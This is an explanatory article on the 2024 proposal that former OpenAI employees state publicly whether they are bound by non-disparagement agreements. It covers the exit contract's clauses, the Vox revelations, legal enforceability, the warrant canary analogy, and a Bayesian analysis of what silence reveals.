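# Non-disparagement canaries: the 2024 proposal that former OpenAI staff say publicly whether they are free to criticise the company

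## What did OpenAI's exit agreements forbid, and how did they become public?

A non-disparagement canary is a public statement by a current or former employee that they are not bound by any promise to refrain from criticising their company. aysja and Adam Scholl proposed the practice on 30 May 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on the risks of AI. They had OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in mind. Two weeks earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Since people who had made the promise could not safely admit it, the proposal relied on those who had not made it to say so.

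Most of the legal terms involved are ordinary. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to make damaging or critical statements about a company. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep specified information secret, and technology companies routinely ask for one to protect their research. A general release commonly means that a departing employee gives up the right to sue over anything that happened during the job. Employers usually pay for these promises with severance money.

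OpenAI instead used equity that its staff had already earned. According to Vox, OpenAI employees often get most of their expected pay as a stake in the company's value, held in "units" that vest, or become earned, over time. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract governing a holding company for the equity, a quarter of a person's units vest after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three. Staff tend to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. But OpenAI is a private company, so they can't sell their units on a stock exchange. They have to wait for a tender offer, which is a sale the company arranges for staff and former staff. There had been three by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

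### The General Release

Vox published three versions of the exit paperwork. The 2024 version, titled "General Release" (OpenAI, 2024), was a contract of 25 numbered clauses that went well beyond a waiver.

Under Clause 1, an employee who signs keeps the units that have vested by their last day and gets nothing else, not even severance pay. In exchange, the employee gives up almost every kind of legal claim, including claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination and whistleblowing. So far this is an ordinary general release, though not a generous one.

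Clause 10 requires the employee to keep the "terms and monetary settlement amount" of the agreement confidential "now and forever". The employee may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but is liable if any of them talks. The clause makes exceptions for disclosures that the law requires, rights under federal labour law that nobody can sign away, and information about sexual harassment.

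Piper (2024), in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, wrote that even acknowledging the NDA's existence would violate it. Clause 10 is narrower, covering the terms and the sum but not mentioning the existence of the agreement. In practice the difference is small. A former employee who said "I signed an exit agreement" might comply with clause 10, but one who said "I signed a promise not to criticise OpenAI" would be disclosing a term. Clause 12, which protects OpenAI's proprietary information, also includes "contract provisions" among the things an employee must keep secret. Someone with a lot of money at stake would be sensible to say nothing. The result was a concealed non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise that the signer is also forbidden to disclose.

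That promise is in clause 14. The employee agrees not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, recruits, suppliers or investors, among others. They also agree not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The protection extends to OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and equity holders. The clause has no end date and does not limit the ban to false statements. It exempts the same labour-law rights as clause 10, along with compliance with laws and official orders. People later disputed how much honest criticism the phrase "reasonably calculated" allows. OpenAI promises nothing in return, so the non-disparagement is not mutual, which became important when OpenAI started releasing people from the promise.

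Under clause 11, an employee who breaks the confidentiality or non-disparagement terms is liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. If OpenAI establishes the breach, it can also recover whatever it gave the employee under the agreement, explicitly including equity, plus its legal fees. Since vested units are the only thing it gave, one proven breach could cost a former employee every unit they held. Signing therefore did not make the equity safe. It moved the threat from the week of departure to the rest of the person's life. (Clause 11 also refers to "non-competition" obligations in the agreement, although none of the 25 clauses contains one, which suggests that somebody adapted a template.)

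Two procedural clauses became important later. Clause 19 says the agreement can be changed only in writing, signed by both sides. Clause 20 sends disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, with no judge or jury, although either side may still ask a court for an injunction. The two sides split the arbitration fees, and the loser generally pays the winner's legal fees.

### The pressure to sign

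The requirement to sign a release was in place before people left. The Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, gave departing members 60 days to deliver a general release of claims. Otherwise the company would cancel their units and reduce them to zero. OpenAI repeated the rule in its 2024 separation letter, above the names of Jason Kwon, then its general counsel, and Diane Yoon, its vice president of people.

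In practice, people had much less time. Clause 24 voids the General Release if the employee does not sign within seven days. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after a week. When one person asked for another week to read them, an OpenAI representative said the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity", but was also assured that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

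In *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a conversation with someone who writes employment agreements for a living and had got in touch to defend OpenAI's terms as mostly standard. This person thought that anyone with equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but objected to a seven-day deadline, saying that 21 days would be more typical, and to stretching a "release of claims" into a secret lifetime ban on criticism. Mowshowitz also wrote that OpenAI extended the deadline when people pushed back.

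One former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. In later documents to him, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel units, but warned that anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Since a tender offer is the normal way to turn units into money, exclusion could make the equity nearly worthless even though the owner still formally held it.

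The Aestas agreement gave the company several ways to do this. Its manager, an OpenAI entity, decides when a tender offer happens, at what price, and who may take part. The company could also buy out a former employee's interest at any time at "Fair Market Value", and Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's official figure for that value was $0. Finally, the company could cancel the vested units of a member it had removed on certain grounds, such as a good-faith finding that their continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests. Vox described this last power as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed. The text is somewhat narrower than that, but still broad enough to worry critics.

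When Vox asked whether OpenAI used tender offers in this way, the company replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Mowshowitz pointed out that this left open whether it mattered what they had signed. Timing matters as well as price, and CNBC found that former staff typically sold months after current staff.

### May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. In a statement of 4 June, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said the paperwork and his communications with the company made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and it accepted his decision.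 In a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted, he put the equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million.

Because he had refused to sign, he had taken on no new duty to keep quiet about the exit terms. On 17 May Vox published Piper's first story, which described the agreement and cited him by name. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team (its group working on the control of future, much more capable AI), had resigned that week, and people outside the company were wondering why former staff said so little. After publication OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. Asked about that, an OpenAI spokesperson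 replied that the statement "reflects reality".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, said that this should never have been there, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was responsible for the delay.

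Vox's second story, on 22 May, compared these apologies with documents that OpenAI's executives had signed. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive exit agreement. Altman's signature appeared three times on the final page of the Aestas agreement. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether this contradicted what Altman had said.

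Altman signed a contract containing the cancellation rule 13 months before he said he had not known about it. The signatures do not prove that he read that passage of a long and technical document, and the passage calls for a release of claims without mentioning disparagement. Mowshowitz found the claim of ignorance implausible, arguing that lawyers do not slip a term this unusual into a company's documents without consulting anyone. He also noted that Piper had found the old language in papers dated 29 April 2024, when, by its own account, OpenAI had already noticed the problem.

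OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity has held up better. Piper initially reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his, but he resigned in April, so his 60 days had not run out when the company changed course. The claim also fits everything the former staff described. Vox reported that most people gave in and signed, so OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat against them.

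In response to the second story, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. On 23 May, it sent a message to former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI said in the message that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipients had signed. Bloomberg wrote that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not say who the rest were or how many there were.

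### Could OpenAI have enforced it?

Probably not easily, although the lawyers who commented in public were arguing from general principles and cited no ruling on this contract.

The first difficulty is that a contract normally needs consideration, meaning each side must give something. A lawyer who posts as Vilfredo's Ghost argued in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* (2024) that OpenAI had given nothing. An employer can impose new terms on current staff because it offers continued employment in exchange. But vested units already belong to the employee, so letting the employee keep them is not a new benefit.

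OpenAI could have replied that the units were conditional from the beginning, since staff had accepted documents containing the 60-day rule long before they left. The argument then depends on what "general release" meant in those documents. Vilfredo's Ghost held that contract law does not permit such surprises, because people who agreed to a general release had agreed to waive claims, and a lifetime non-disparagement clause is not a standard part of one. The Aestas agreement mostly supports this. It requires a release of claims relating to the company up to the date of departure and does not mention criticism or secrecy. On that reading, a short waiver from the employee's own lawyer might have satisfied it. But the agreement also requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI could have relied on those words, although if they allowed it to add any demand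 it liked, the units had never really vested for anyone.

Vilfredo's Ghost cautioned that they were not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts. They thought that people who had already signed might be in a worse position than people yet to leave. They also said OpenAI could have fixed the consideration problem by giving something small in return, such as making the non-disparagement mutual. The standard form contained nothing like this, but anyone who had negotiated a mutual clause would find it harder to escape, and OpenAI kept those clauses in force. Anyone who got something extra for signing would also find it harder to escape. Leopold Aschenbrenner refused to sign the exit documents, though he has said that OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he did. OpenAI had fired him shortly before that equity, his first, was due to vest.

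Federal labour law was another possible ground for challenging the agreements. Matt Bruenig, a lawyer who has challenged similar clauses, noted that employers may not forbid people to speak about working conditions, but that a ban on other kinds of criticism can be legal. The law would therefore protect a complaint about hours or pay, but would do much less to protect a researcher who wanted to say that OpenAI was careless about the dangers of its models. Kokotajlo had given up his equity to be free to make that kind of criticism.

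It was also doubtful whether former employees could enforce OpenAI's promise to release them. Mowshowitz argued that the message of 23 May was not legally binding, because there was no new agreement and no consideration for one, and that a company which says it does not "intend" to enforce a clause can change its mind. Clause 19 gives this worry some support, because it requires amendments to be in writing and signed by both sides. But it treats waivers separately and sets no particular form for them, so a former employee could argue that OpenAI had waived its rights. I would be surprised if OpenAI tried to enforce the non-disparagement clause after publicly apologising for it, but that expectation gives former employees no legal protection.

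Control over tender offers raised none of these problems for OpenAI, because the Aestas agreement let the company choose who could take part without an arbitrator's approval. The message of 23 May did not mention tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that in at least two earlier rounds, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity while current employees could sell $10 million. It also reported, in late June, that OpenAI would now treat the two groups the same. When SoftBank bought staff equity that December, every eligible participant could sell up to $10 million, though Fortune (2024) reported that current employees would get priority if too many people wanted to sell.

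## What does the proposal ask people to do, and how could silence become evidence?

aysja and Scholl began with a list. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, they wrote that they had been curious about who OpenAI might have silenced and where those people worked now. They compiled an incomplete spreadsheet of former staff, using some data from a project called AI Watch, and concluded that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreement. In the version that aysja (2024) first posted, only three of them had publicly reported being released. A later edit raised that to five.

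The figure of 500 counts former staff, whether or not they are known to have signed. aysja and Scholl thought most had probably signed, because OpenAI threatened to take equity from those who refused. But the threat did not apply to everyone on the list. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a non-profit, pointed out that staff had no equity then, so the exit agreement did not mention taking it away.

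Any former employee who is not bound by a non-disparagement obligation can comment under the post or send an email, and aysja and Scholl will update that person's entry in the spreadsheet. This includes people who never received the agreement, people who refused it and people whom OpenAI has since released. Participants do not have to criticise OpenAI.

Some of these people's new jobs alarmed aysja and Scholl most. The original post counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations, which test whether AI models are dangerous. It named nine who held senior positions, including at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. aysja and Scholl found it hard to trust that anyone could evaluate or regulate AI effectively while legally barred from criticising one of the leading companies. They encouraged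 any of the nine who were not bound by a non-disparagement agreement to say so publicly.

Four of the nine later came off the list. Three reported that they had never signed, and one reported a recent release. These removals show that being on the list proved little, although nine people are too few to support an estimate for the other 500, and those who answered were not a random sample.

### The dispute over clause 14

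The risk to a signer in one of these jobs depended partly on what clause 14 forbids. aysja and Scholl read it as banning any action that might make OpenAI less valuable, which would presumably include a good deal of regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, disagreed in the comments, disclosing that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been subject to one of the agreements until recently.

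Hilton argued that people who work on policy or evaluations already avoid disparaging AI companies in public because they don't want to look partisan. He said he would be surprised if the agreement had constrained them in their official duties, and that several of the jobs required them to give up or donate equity in AI companies anyway. After some pushback, he conceded that his first comment had been too strong. He wrote that OpenAI's issuing the agreements so widely and aggressively was "highly inappropriate", and that the damage was greater when the signer was more prominent and credible. But he still thought the post had badly misread the clause.

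One of the post's authors replied that they were not a lawyer and might be wrong. As they understood it, "interference" in a contract usually means anything that disrupts, damages or impairs a business, and OpenAI had written the clause so broadly that the author took it to cover the company's valuation too. On 1 June they added a note to the post with Hilton's view that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. They said they weren't confident he was wrong, and would update the post if they came to agree with him.

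The text supports Hilton on this point. Its list of protected relationships runs from staff to investors but omits regulators and customers. An official who drafted a costly safety rule would not obviously be interfering with anyone on that list, although a lawyer could argue that the rule had deterred investors.

But the worry about evaluators doesn't depend on the broad reading, because the ban on disparagement applies either way. Another commenter suggested that if an evaluation was especially critical of OpenAI compared with its competitors, its lead author might reasonably fear that it would count as disparagement, and that OpenAI would find some way to cost them money regardless. More broadly, the commenter argued that even if a signer could truthfully swear that the agreement had never influenced their work, outsiders would be unwise to believe them on their word alone.

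### Warrant canaries

The idea of a canary had come up two days earlier, on 28 May, when Mowshowitz published *OpenAI Fallout*. It quoted a suggestion by someone posting as Prerat that everyone should have a page on their website saying "I'm not under a secret NDA that I can't even mention exists", and take it down if they ever have to sign one. Commenters discussed whether this would work. One listed the only NDA they believed they had ever signed, which DeepMind had required around 2017 before letting them into its London offices for lunch. Another proposed a standard wording that began "As of June 2024", so some of the discussion probably took place after aysja and Scholl had posted.

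Several of these people had the warrant canary in mind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes it as a regularly published statement that a company has not received a type of legal order that it would be forbidden to disclose. A common example is the national security letter, which lets the FBI demand customer records without first asking a judge. It usually comes with a gag that forbids the company to reveal that the letter exists. A company with a canary might state in a report every six months that it has received no such letters. If one arrives, the company leaves that statement out of its next report, and readers can infer why. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of carbon monoxide. According to Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*, the first warrant canaries were library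 signs that said the FBI had not been there and advised readers to watch for the sign's removal.

The legal theory is that the American government can forbid speech more easily than it can compel a lie. The First Amendment restricts both, but courts have been especially hostile to compelled speech. EFF cites a ruling that New Hampshire could not make its citizens display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their number plates. In the few cases where courts have allowed compelled speech, such as some cigarette health warnings, they have tended to require it to be true. EFF knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech, but it also knew of none that had upheld a warrant canary. It advised companies that received a secret order to go to court before doing anything else.

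Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, argued that courts should apply strict scrutiny if the government forced a company to keep publishing a canary that had become false. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts already apply it when the government forces people outside commerce to say true things, so the case for applying it to forced false statements is stronger. The government might also struggle to show narrow tailoring, because it already let some companies report the orders they received in broad numerical ranges and could let a company with a canary do the same instead of making it lie. The government would probably answer that even a range would reveal the change from no orders to at least one.

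No court has settled the question, although a lawsuit by Twitter came fairly close to raising it. In October 2014, the company sued for the right to publish more about the orders it received, including the word "zero" where that was true. Just Security noted that most observers had expected a lawsuit in which the government tried to stop a company from removing its canary. Because Twitter instead asked for permission first, the courts would have to decide whether it could make a true statement, not whether the government could force it to make a false one.

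Twitter lost in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied strict scrutiny and found that the government had met it, relying heavily on classified evidence. By then Congress had written the numerical ranges into law, and every range started at zero, so a company that had received one kind of order could not say that it had received none of another kind. The FBI had argued that such details would show adversaries which services were safe to use, and the judges agreed. EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to national security claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, which uses Twitter's new name.

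This leaves compelled lies undecided, but it's a bad sign for warrant canaries. Wexler had acknowledged that if courts upheld the gags even as classic prior restraints (bans on speech before it happens, which judges view with the most suspicion), they would probably allow compelled canaries too. The Ninth Circuit did not go that far, since it refused Twitter's request for a test tougher than strict scrutiny. The security expert Bruce Schneier had always doubted that judges would accept the device. In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016), he called it a "high-school trick" that "won't fool judges for a minute", though he admitted that it seemed to be working so far.

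Even where canaries are legal, people have had trouble interpreting them. EFF and several partners ran Canary Watch for a year and were tracking almost 70 canaries when it closed. EFF reported that companies updated their canaries late or not at all, moved them to new addresses, reworded them slightly, or removed them and later put them back unchanged. These changes and delays caused many false alarms. Apple had caused one in 2014 when it dropped a sentence about surveillance orders, probably because it had changed the format of its report. When the storage company SpiderOak's canary disappeared in 2018, the company said the canary had merely changed. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, replied that a change in a canary is the warning, so SpiderOak had either received a secret order or misunderstood its own canary, and that "no one knows" which.

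### A canary against a contract

Prerat's web page would be a true warrant canary, posted in advance and removed when a gag is imposed. By 30 May it was too late for former OpenAI staff to do this, because most of those who would sign a non-disparagement agreement had already signed. aysja and Scholl's proposal instead asks them to say publicly whether they are free to criticise the company. A commenter defending it gave an example with three imaginary former employees. If OpenAI has released Bob and Joe but not Alice, and Bob and Joe say they are free, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

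Readers of a warrant canary compare a company's report with its previous one, so a missing sentence is at least a change that needs explaining. Alice has made no earlier statement, so readers can only compare her with other people, who may differ from her in many ways besides what they signed.

The other big difference is that a company, not a government, imposed the gag. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so the argument about compelled lies doesn't apply. The commenter who raised this problem, who was not a lawyer, believed private contracts can require people to speak. They had found nothing that barred a contract from requiring a statement both sides knew to be false, though a court might refuse to enforce such a contract as unconscionable or against public policy.

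They nevertheless expected the canary to work, because it was hard to imagine OpenAI suing a former employee for not volunteering a lie, especially when the silence could mean other things. The exit agreement, as quoted in the post, didn't require signers to deny its existence. But it did forbid them to disclose its terms "directly or indirectly", and OpenAI could have argued that taking down a web page like Prerat's was an indirect disclosure. aysja and Scholl's version avoids this problem because someone who is bound by an agreement does nothing. However, the ambiguity that protects a silent person from a lawsuit also makes their silence harder to interpret.

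The same commenter warned that the method could stop working if companies wrote future NDAs with it in mind. The crudest way would be a clause requiring signers to say they are free to criticise the company. Enforcing it would be risky, because the company would have to ask a court or an arbitrator to punish someone for telling the truth.

A company could counter the proposal more effectively just by requiring more silence. Another commenter mentioned that Australia had made it illegal to disclose whether information about some warrants exists. A company could copy this by asking every departing employee to sign an agreement to keep quiet about whether they had promised not to criticise it. Then nobody who signed could make the statements the proposal depends on. People who refused to sign anything, as Kokotajlo did, could still speak, but they would be few, and their statements would reveal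 nothing about the people who had signed.

### How much does silence tell?

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the people who are free to speak. Its numbers are not estimates of what happened at OpenAI.

Suppose that a share b of former employees are bound and that bound people never speak. Everyone else is free, and each free person makes a public statement with probability s. The silent group then contains all the bound people, plus the free people who didn't bother. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent person is bound is:

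P(bound | silent) = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

In a group of 100 former employees, of whom 20 are bound, b is 0.2. If only 5% of the free people speak, 4 make statements and 96 stay silent. The bound people are then about 0.21 of the silent group, up from 0.20 before anyone spoke, so silence is almost no evidence that someone is bound. If 90% of the free people speak, 72 make statements and 28 stay silent, and the bound people are about 0.71 of the silent group.

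The result also depends heavily on how common the promise was to begin with:

| Share bound (b) | 5% of free people speak | 50% speak | 90% speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Even in the case that gives 0.71, 8 of the 28 silent people are free to criticise the company, so anyone who treated silence as proof that someone is bound by an agreement would be wrong about two people in seven.

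The denominator is the share of the whole group that stayed silent, which an outsider can count. The post and its footnotes account for roughly a dozen people who had said they were free, out of more than 500. At that rate, silence would raise a starting estimate of 0.20 to about 0.205. An outsider cannot work out b from this count, because about a dozen people would speak if all 500 were free and one in forty spoke, or if 480 were bound and 12 of the other 20 spoke. aysja and Scholl inferred from the small number of public confirmations that OpenAI had probably not sent its release emails to everyone. That may have been a reasonable suspicion, but the number is equally consistent with OpenAI releasing everyone and most people not caring enough to say so.

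The formula also assumes, surely wrongly, that every free person is equally likely to speak. Some never saw the post. One commenter found it unsurprising that ordinary employees stayed quiet but was surprised by the silence of people in policy and evaluations, who had more reason to clear up any doubt. If that is right, s is higher among them and their silence is stronger evidence of a restriction. Hilton's point about not wanting to look partisan suggests a lower s, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. People also influence each other, so one prominent statement might prompt ten more, and one cautious lawyer might keep several clients quiet.

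Some former staff may be only partly free. OpenAI could release someone from the promise not to criticise it while leaving the confidentiality clause in force. That person could criticise the company publicly but might not feel able to say why they now could. In the formula, they would count as a free person who stays silent, so they would lower s even though their silence didn't come from indifference.

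Finally, a bound person might lie. Suppose that in the example with 90% speaking, half of the 20 bound people falsely declared themselves free. The silent group would shrink to 18, of whom 10 were bound, and the probability would fall from 0.71 to about 0.56. The statements would also become less reliable, since 10 of the 82 people who claimed to be free would not be. A bound person has some motive to lie if silence starts to look suspicious, and OpenAI would be unlikely to complain. But the signed agreement might later become public and expose the lie.

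## Who answered, and what did the silence of the others mean?

About a dozen former employees and board members said publicly that they were free to criticise OpenAI. Some had never received the exit agreement, at least one had refused it, and several had signed it and later heard that OpenAI was releasing them from it. Only those who signed can tell outsiders whether OpenAI kept its May 2024 promise to release former staff. The answers below come from *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* and the comments under it.

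| Person | Signed? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, research director at the UK AI Safety Institute | No | Left before any of his equity vested |
| Chris Painter, head of policy at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Not knowingly | Never owned OpenAI equity |
| Remco Zwetsloot, executive director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service | No | Left OpenAI in 2018 |
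| Daniel Kokotajlo | No | Refused when OpenAI offered it |
| Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger | No | Either refused it or never received it |
| Holden Karnofsky, former board member | No | Unclear whether OpenAI asked him to sign |
| Beth Barnes, head of research at METR | Yes | OpenAI emailed her a partial release |
| Jacob Hilton | Yes | OpenAI told him it was releasing him |
| A former employee from 2017 | Yes | OpenAI emailed a partial release |

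Irving and Painter had no vested equity for OpenAI to threaten, so their answers settled the question for them but don't make it more suspicious when someone who left with millions of dollars in units says nothing. aysja and Scholl had written that Helen Toner, a former board member, might be bound, but only on the assumption that OpenAI asked its board members to sign something similar. Karnofsky, also a former board member, did not sign, which slightly weakens that assumption.

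Irving's answer began as an argument about what other people could infer. A former colleague pointed out that Irving had posted a Twitter thread during the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023, and that he was clearly willing to disparage OpenAI in public. Someone replied that Irving might be carefully going only as far as he thought he could get away with. Irving endorsed his colleague's argument, but he also apologised for "trying to be cute" and said outright that he had never been under any non-disparagement agreement. The objection to his colleague's argument was fair, since someone bound by such an agreement can still criticise the company if they read the clause narrowly or are willing to take the risk.

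### What the release emails covered

OpenAI sent people different versions of the email. One commenter quoted a version in which the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", and took this to include the clause that kept the agreement secret. The former employee from 2017 received a narrower version, only "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". (A non-solicitation provision usually stops people from recruiting their old colleagues.) In Barnes's email, OpenAI released her from the same two provisions of her General Release and added that it did not intend to enforce them in other documents she had signed.

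Neither version was clearly better to receive. The broad one covered the whole contract but only described OpenAI's intentions, while the narrow one reads more like a real waiver but left the confidentiality clause in force. Barnes thought the agreement's rule on written amendments made the legal status of her own email unclear.

The former employee from 2017 wanted to acknowledge their release publicly, but noticed that the confidentiality clause still seemed to forbid them from revealing that the non-disparagement agreement had ever existed. They said nothing in public and asked OpenAI's HR department for permission, which it gave. They conceded that they might have been "unusually cautious or pedantic", but wondered whether other people were staying silent for the same reason.

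When someone quoted the broader email to them, they concluded that the problem might not affect people who left after 2019, whose agreements and release emails were different. Barnes's case doesn't fit that explanation well. She had owned OpenAI equity, which the company did not give out in its early non-profit years, but she received the narrow release. She announced it anyway, without saying whether she had asked for permission.

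Mowshowitz had already suggested a wording that mostly avoids the difficulty. In *OpenAI Fallout* he encouraged freed people to say, "I am under no legal obligation not to disparage OpenAI", which describes the speaker's current position without disclosing anything about an earlier contract. The 2017 employee had been considering sentences that would disclose one, such as "I used to be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, but now I'm not".

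### Piper's evidence and Hilton's reasons

aysja and Scholl suspected that OpenAI had sent its emails selectively. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* had spelled out how this could work. OpenAI might release some former staff, collect headlines about releasing former staff, and leave out the prominent safety researchers, who would be unable to tell anyone. Another reader asked what evidence could realistically put that suspicion to rest.

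Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, commented on the canaries post that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely retracted the non-disparagement contract. She had been in touch with around half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let OpenAI single them out. Many other former staff had since confirmed that they were released too. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the release email, apart from people with mutual agreements. OpenAI had been less reliable about emailing those who signed before 2019, but in every case she knew of, it released them when they wrote to HR.

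She also thought that anyone left out would probably have contacted her anonymously, and no one had. Breaking the promise would have been unpopular and hard to keep secret, and OpenAI would have gained little from it. When asked about the people in policy and evaluation jobs listed in the post, she guessed that OpenAI had released all of them, if they had ever been subject to the agreement.

Piper's half-dozen sources are better evidence than the LessWrong comments, because she had found them before anyone knew who would be released, and all of them reported back. The commenters selected themselves, and anyone still bound could not join them. If OpenAI had released only 60% of signers, six people picked at random would all have been released about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have selectively kept a large share of signers bound, though a journalist's sources are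 not a random sample.

Six answers are much weaker evidence against a small exception than against a large one. If OpenAI had left out ten people from a group of 500, six people chosen at random would include none of them almost 90% of the time. aysja ended up with roughly this concern, writing that they weren't necessarily imagining that OpenAI had failed to release a large number of people, but were more concerned that it hadn't released many "key people". The absence of any private complaint to Piper is better evidence here, because writing to a reporter anonymously is safer than posting in public, though someone with a fortune at stake might not risk even that.

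Hilton, who believed he was in the same position as most former employees, gave four reasons why people who were free might not say so:

- There was still some legal ambiguity, and OpenAI had other ways to retaliate.
- Some people were taking their time over what they wanted to say.
- Most people don't want to associate themselves publicly with a controversy.
- Most people aren't inclined to disparage a former employer anyway, so they may not think their own situation is a big deal.

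Fear of retaliation is a less reassuring explanation for silence than the others. A person who keeps quiet because OpenAI still controls the sale of their units is no longer bound by the non-disparagement clause, but the company keeps some leverage over them. For an outsider who wants candid criticism, that may be nearly as bad as a contract forbidding it.

aysja found the silence surprising all the same. Many people know who used to work at OpenAI and so know who might be bound, and aysja said that in such a position they would want others to know they were free. A similar reply argued that people in policy and evaluation jobs had a particular reason to speak, since a live non-disparagement obligation should disqualify someone from most of those jobs.

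I think Piper and Hilton had the stronger argument, because Hilton was describing what people usually do, while aysja was describing what a conscientious person ought to want. Piper had also seen the overwhelming majority of people who received the email make no immediate public comment. But she and Hilton could not explain every individual's silence, and aysja was right that people in positions of public trust could have ended the speculation about themselves with one sentence.

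The discussion did not settle who had mutual non-disparagement agreements, which OpenAI had excluded from its promise. Piper wrote that these included Sutskever's and "likely also" those of Anthropic's leaders, some of whom had come from OpenAI. Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered only the people who originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Nobody in the discussion produced such an agreement, and none of the people mentioned took part to confirm or deny having one. One commenter asked whether everyone should now assume that Anthropic's leaders were still bound, but nobody answered.

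### Was it a breach of trust?

Hilton had called most of the problem moot because OpenAI had retracted the contract. One commenter disagreed. They were most worried about people who had signed these contracts and gone into policy or leadership positions without disclosing them, and said the retraction could not undo these "real breaches of trust".

Another participant thought this unfair to the individuals. Many of them might have been willing to ignore the clause, or have forgotten it. The participant added that the clause would be easier to challenge in court if OpenAI used it against someone whose new job required criticism, and that anyone who had sold their equity had less to fear. The participant wanted clear evidence that the agreement had affected someone's decisions or communication before calling it a serious breach, but was still troubled that the situation could arise without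 anybody noticing. They suggested that people taking independent leadership positions should declare any conflicts of interest, including legal obligations.

Evidence that a non-disparagement agreement had kept someone quiet would be hard to get, because a person who complies with one behaves like a person who has no criticisms. The test proposed in response had three steps. First, someone in a position of trust had to make a judgement about OpenAI. Second, they had to say something bland. Third, it later had to emerge independently that they had probably known something bad and withheld it because of the agreement rather than ordinary confidentiality.

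Almost nobody could fail that test, even if the clause had influenced them. Former employees learned most of the damaging things they know about OpenAI at work, and an ordinary NDA would usually cover those, so an investigator could rarely attribute their silence to the non-disparagement clause. An NDA wouldn't cover criticism based on public information, but an official who responds blandly to such criticism might simply not be persuaded by it. The test is a reasonable standard for accusing a named person of misconduct, but it is too strict for deciding who should evaluate OpenAI, because employers normally treat a conflict of interest as a problem before it has produced a bad decision.

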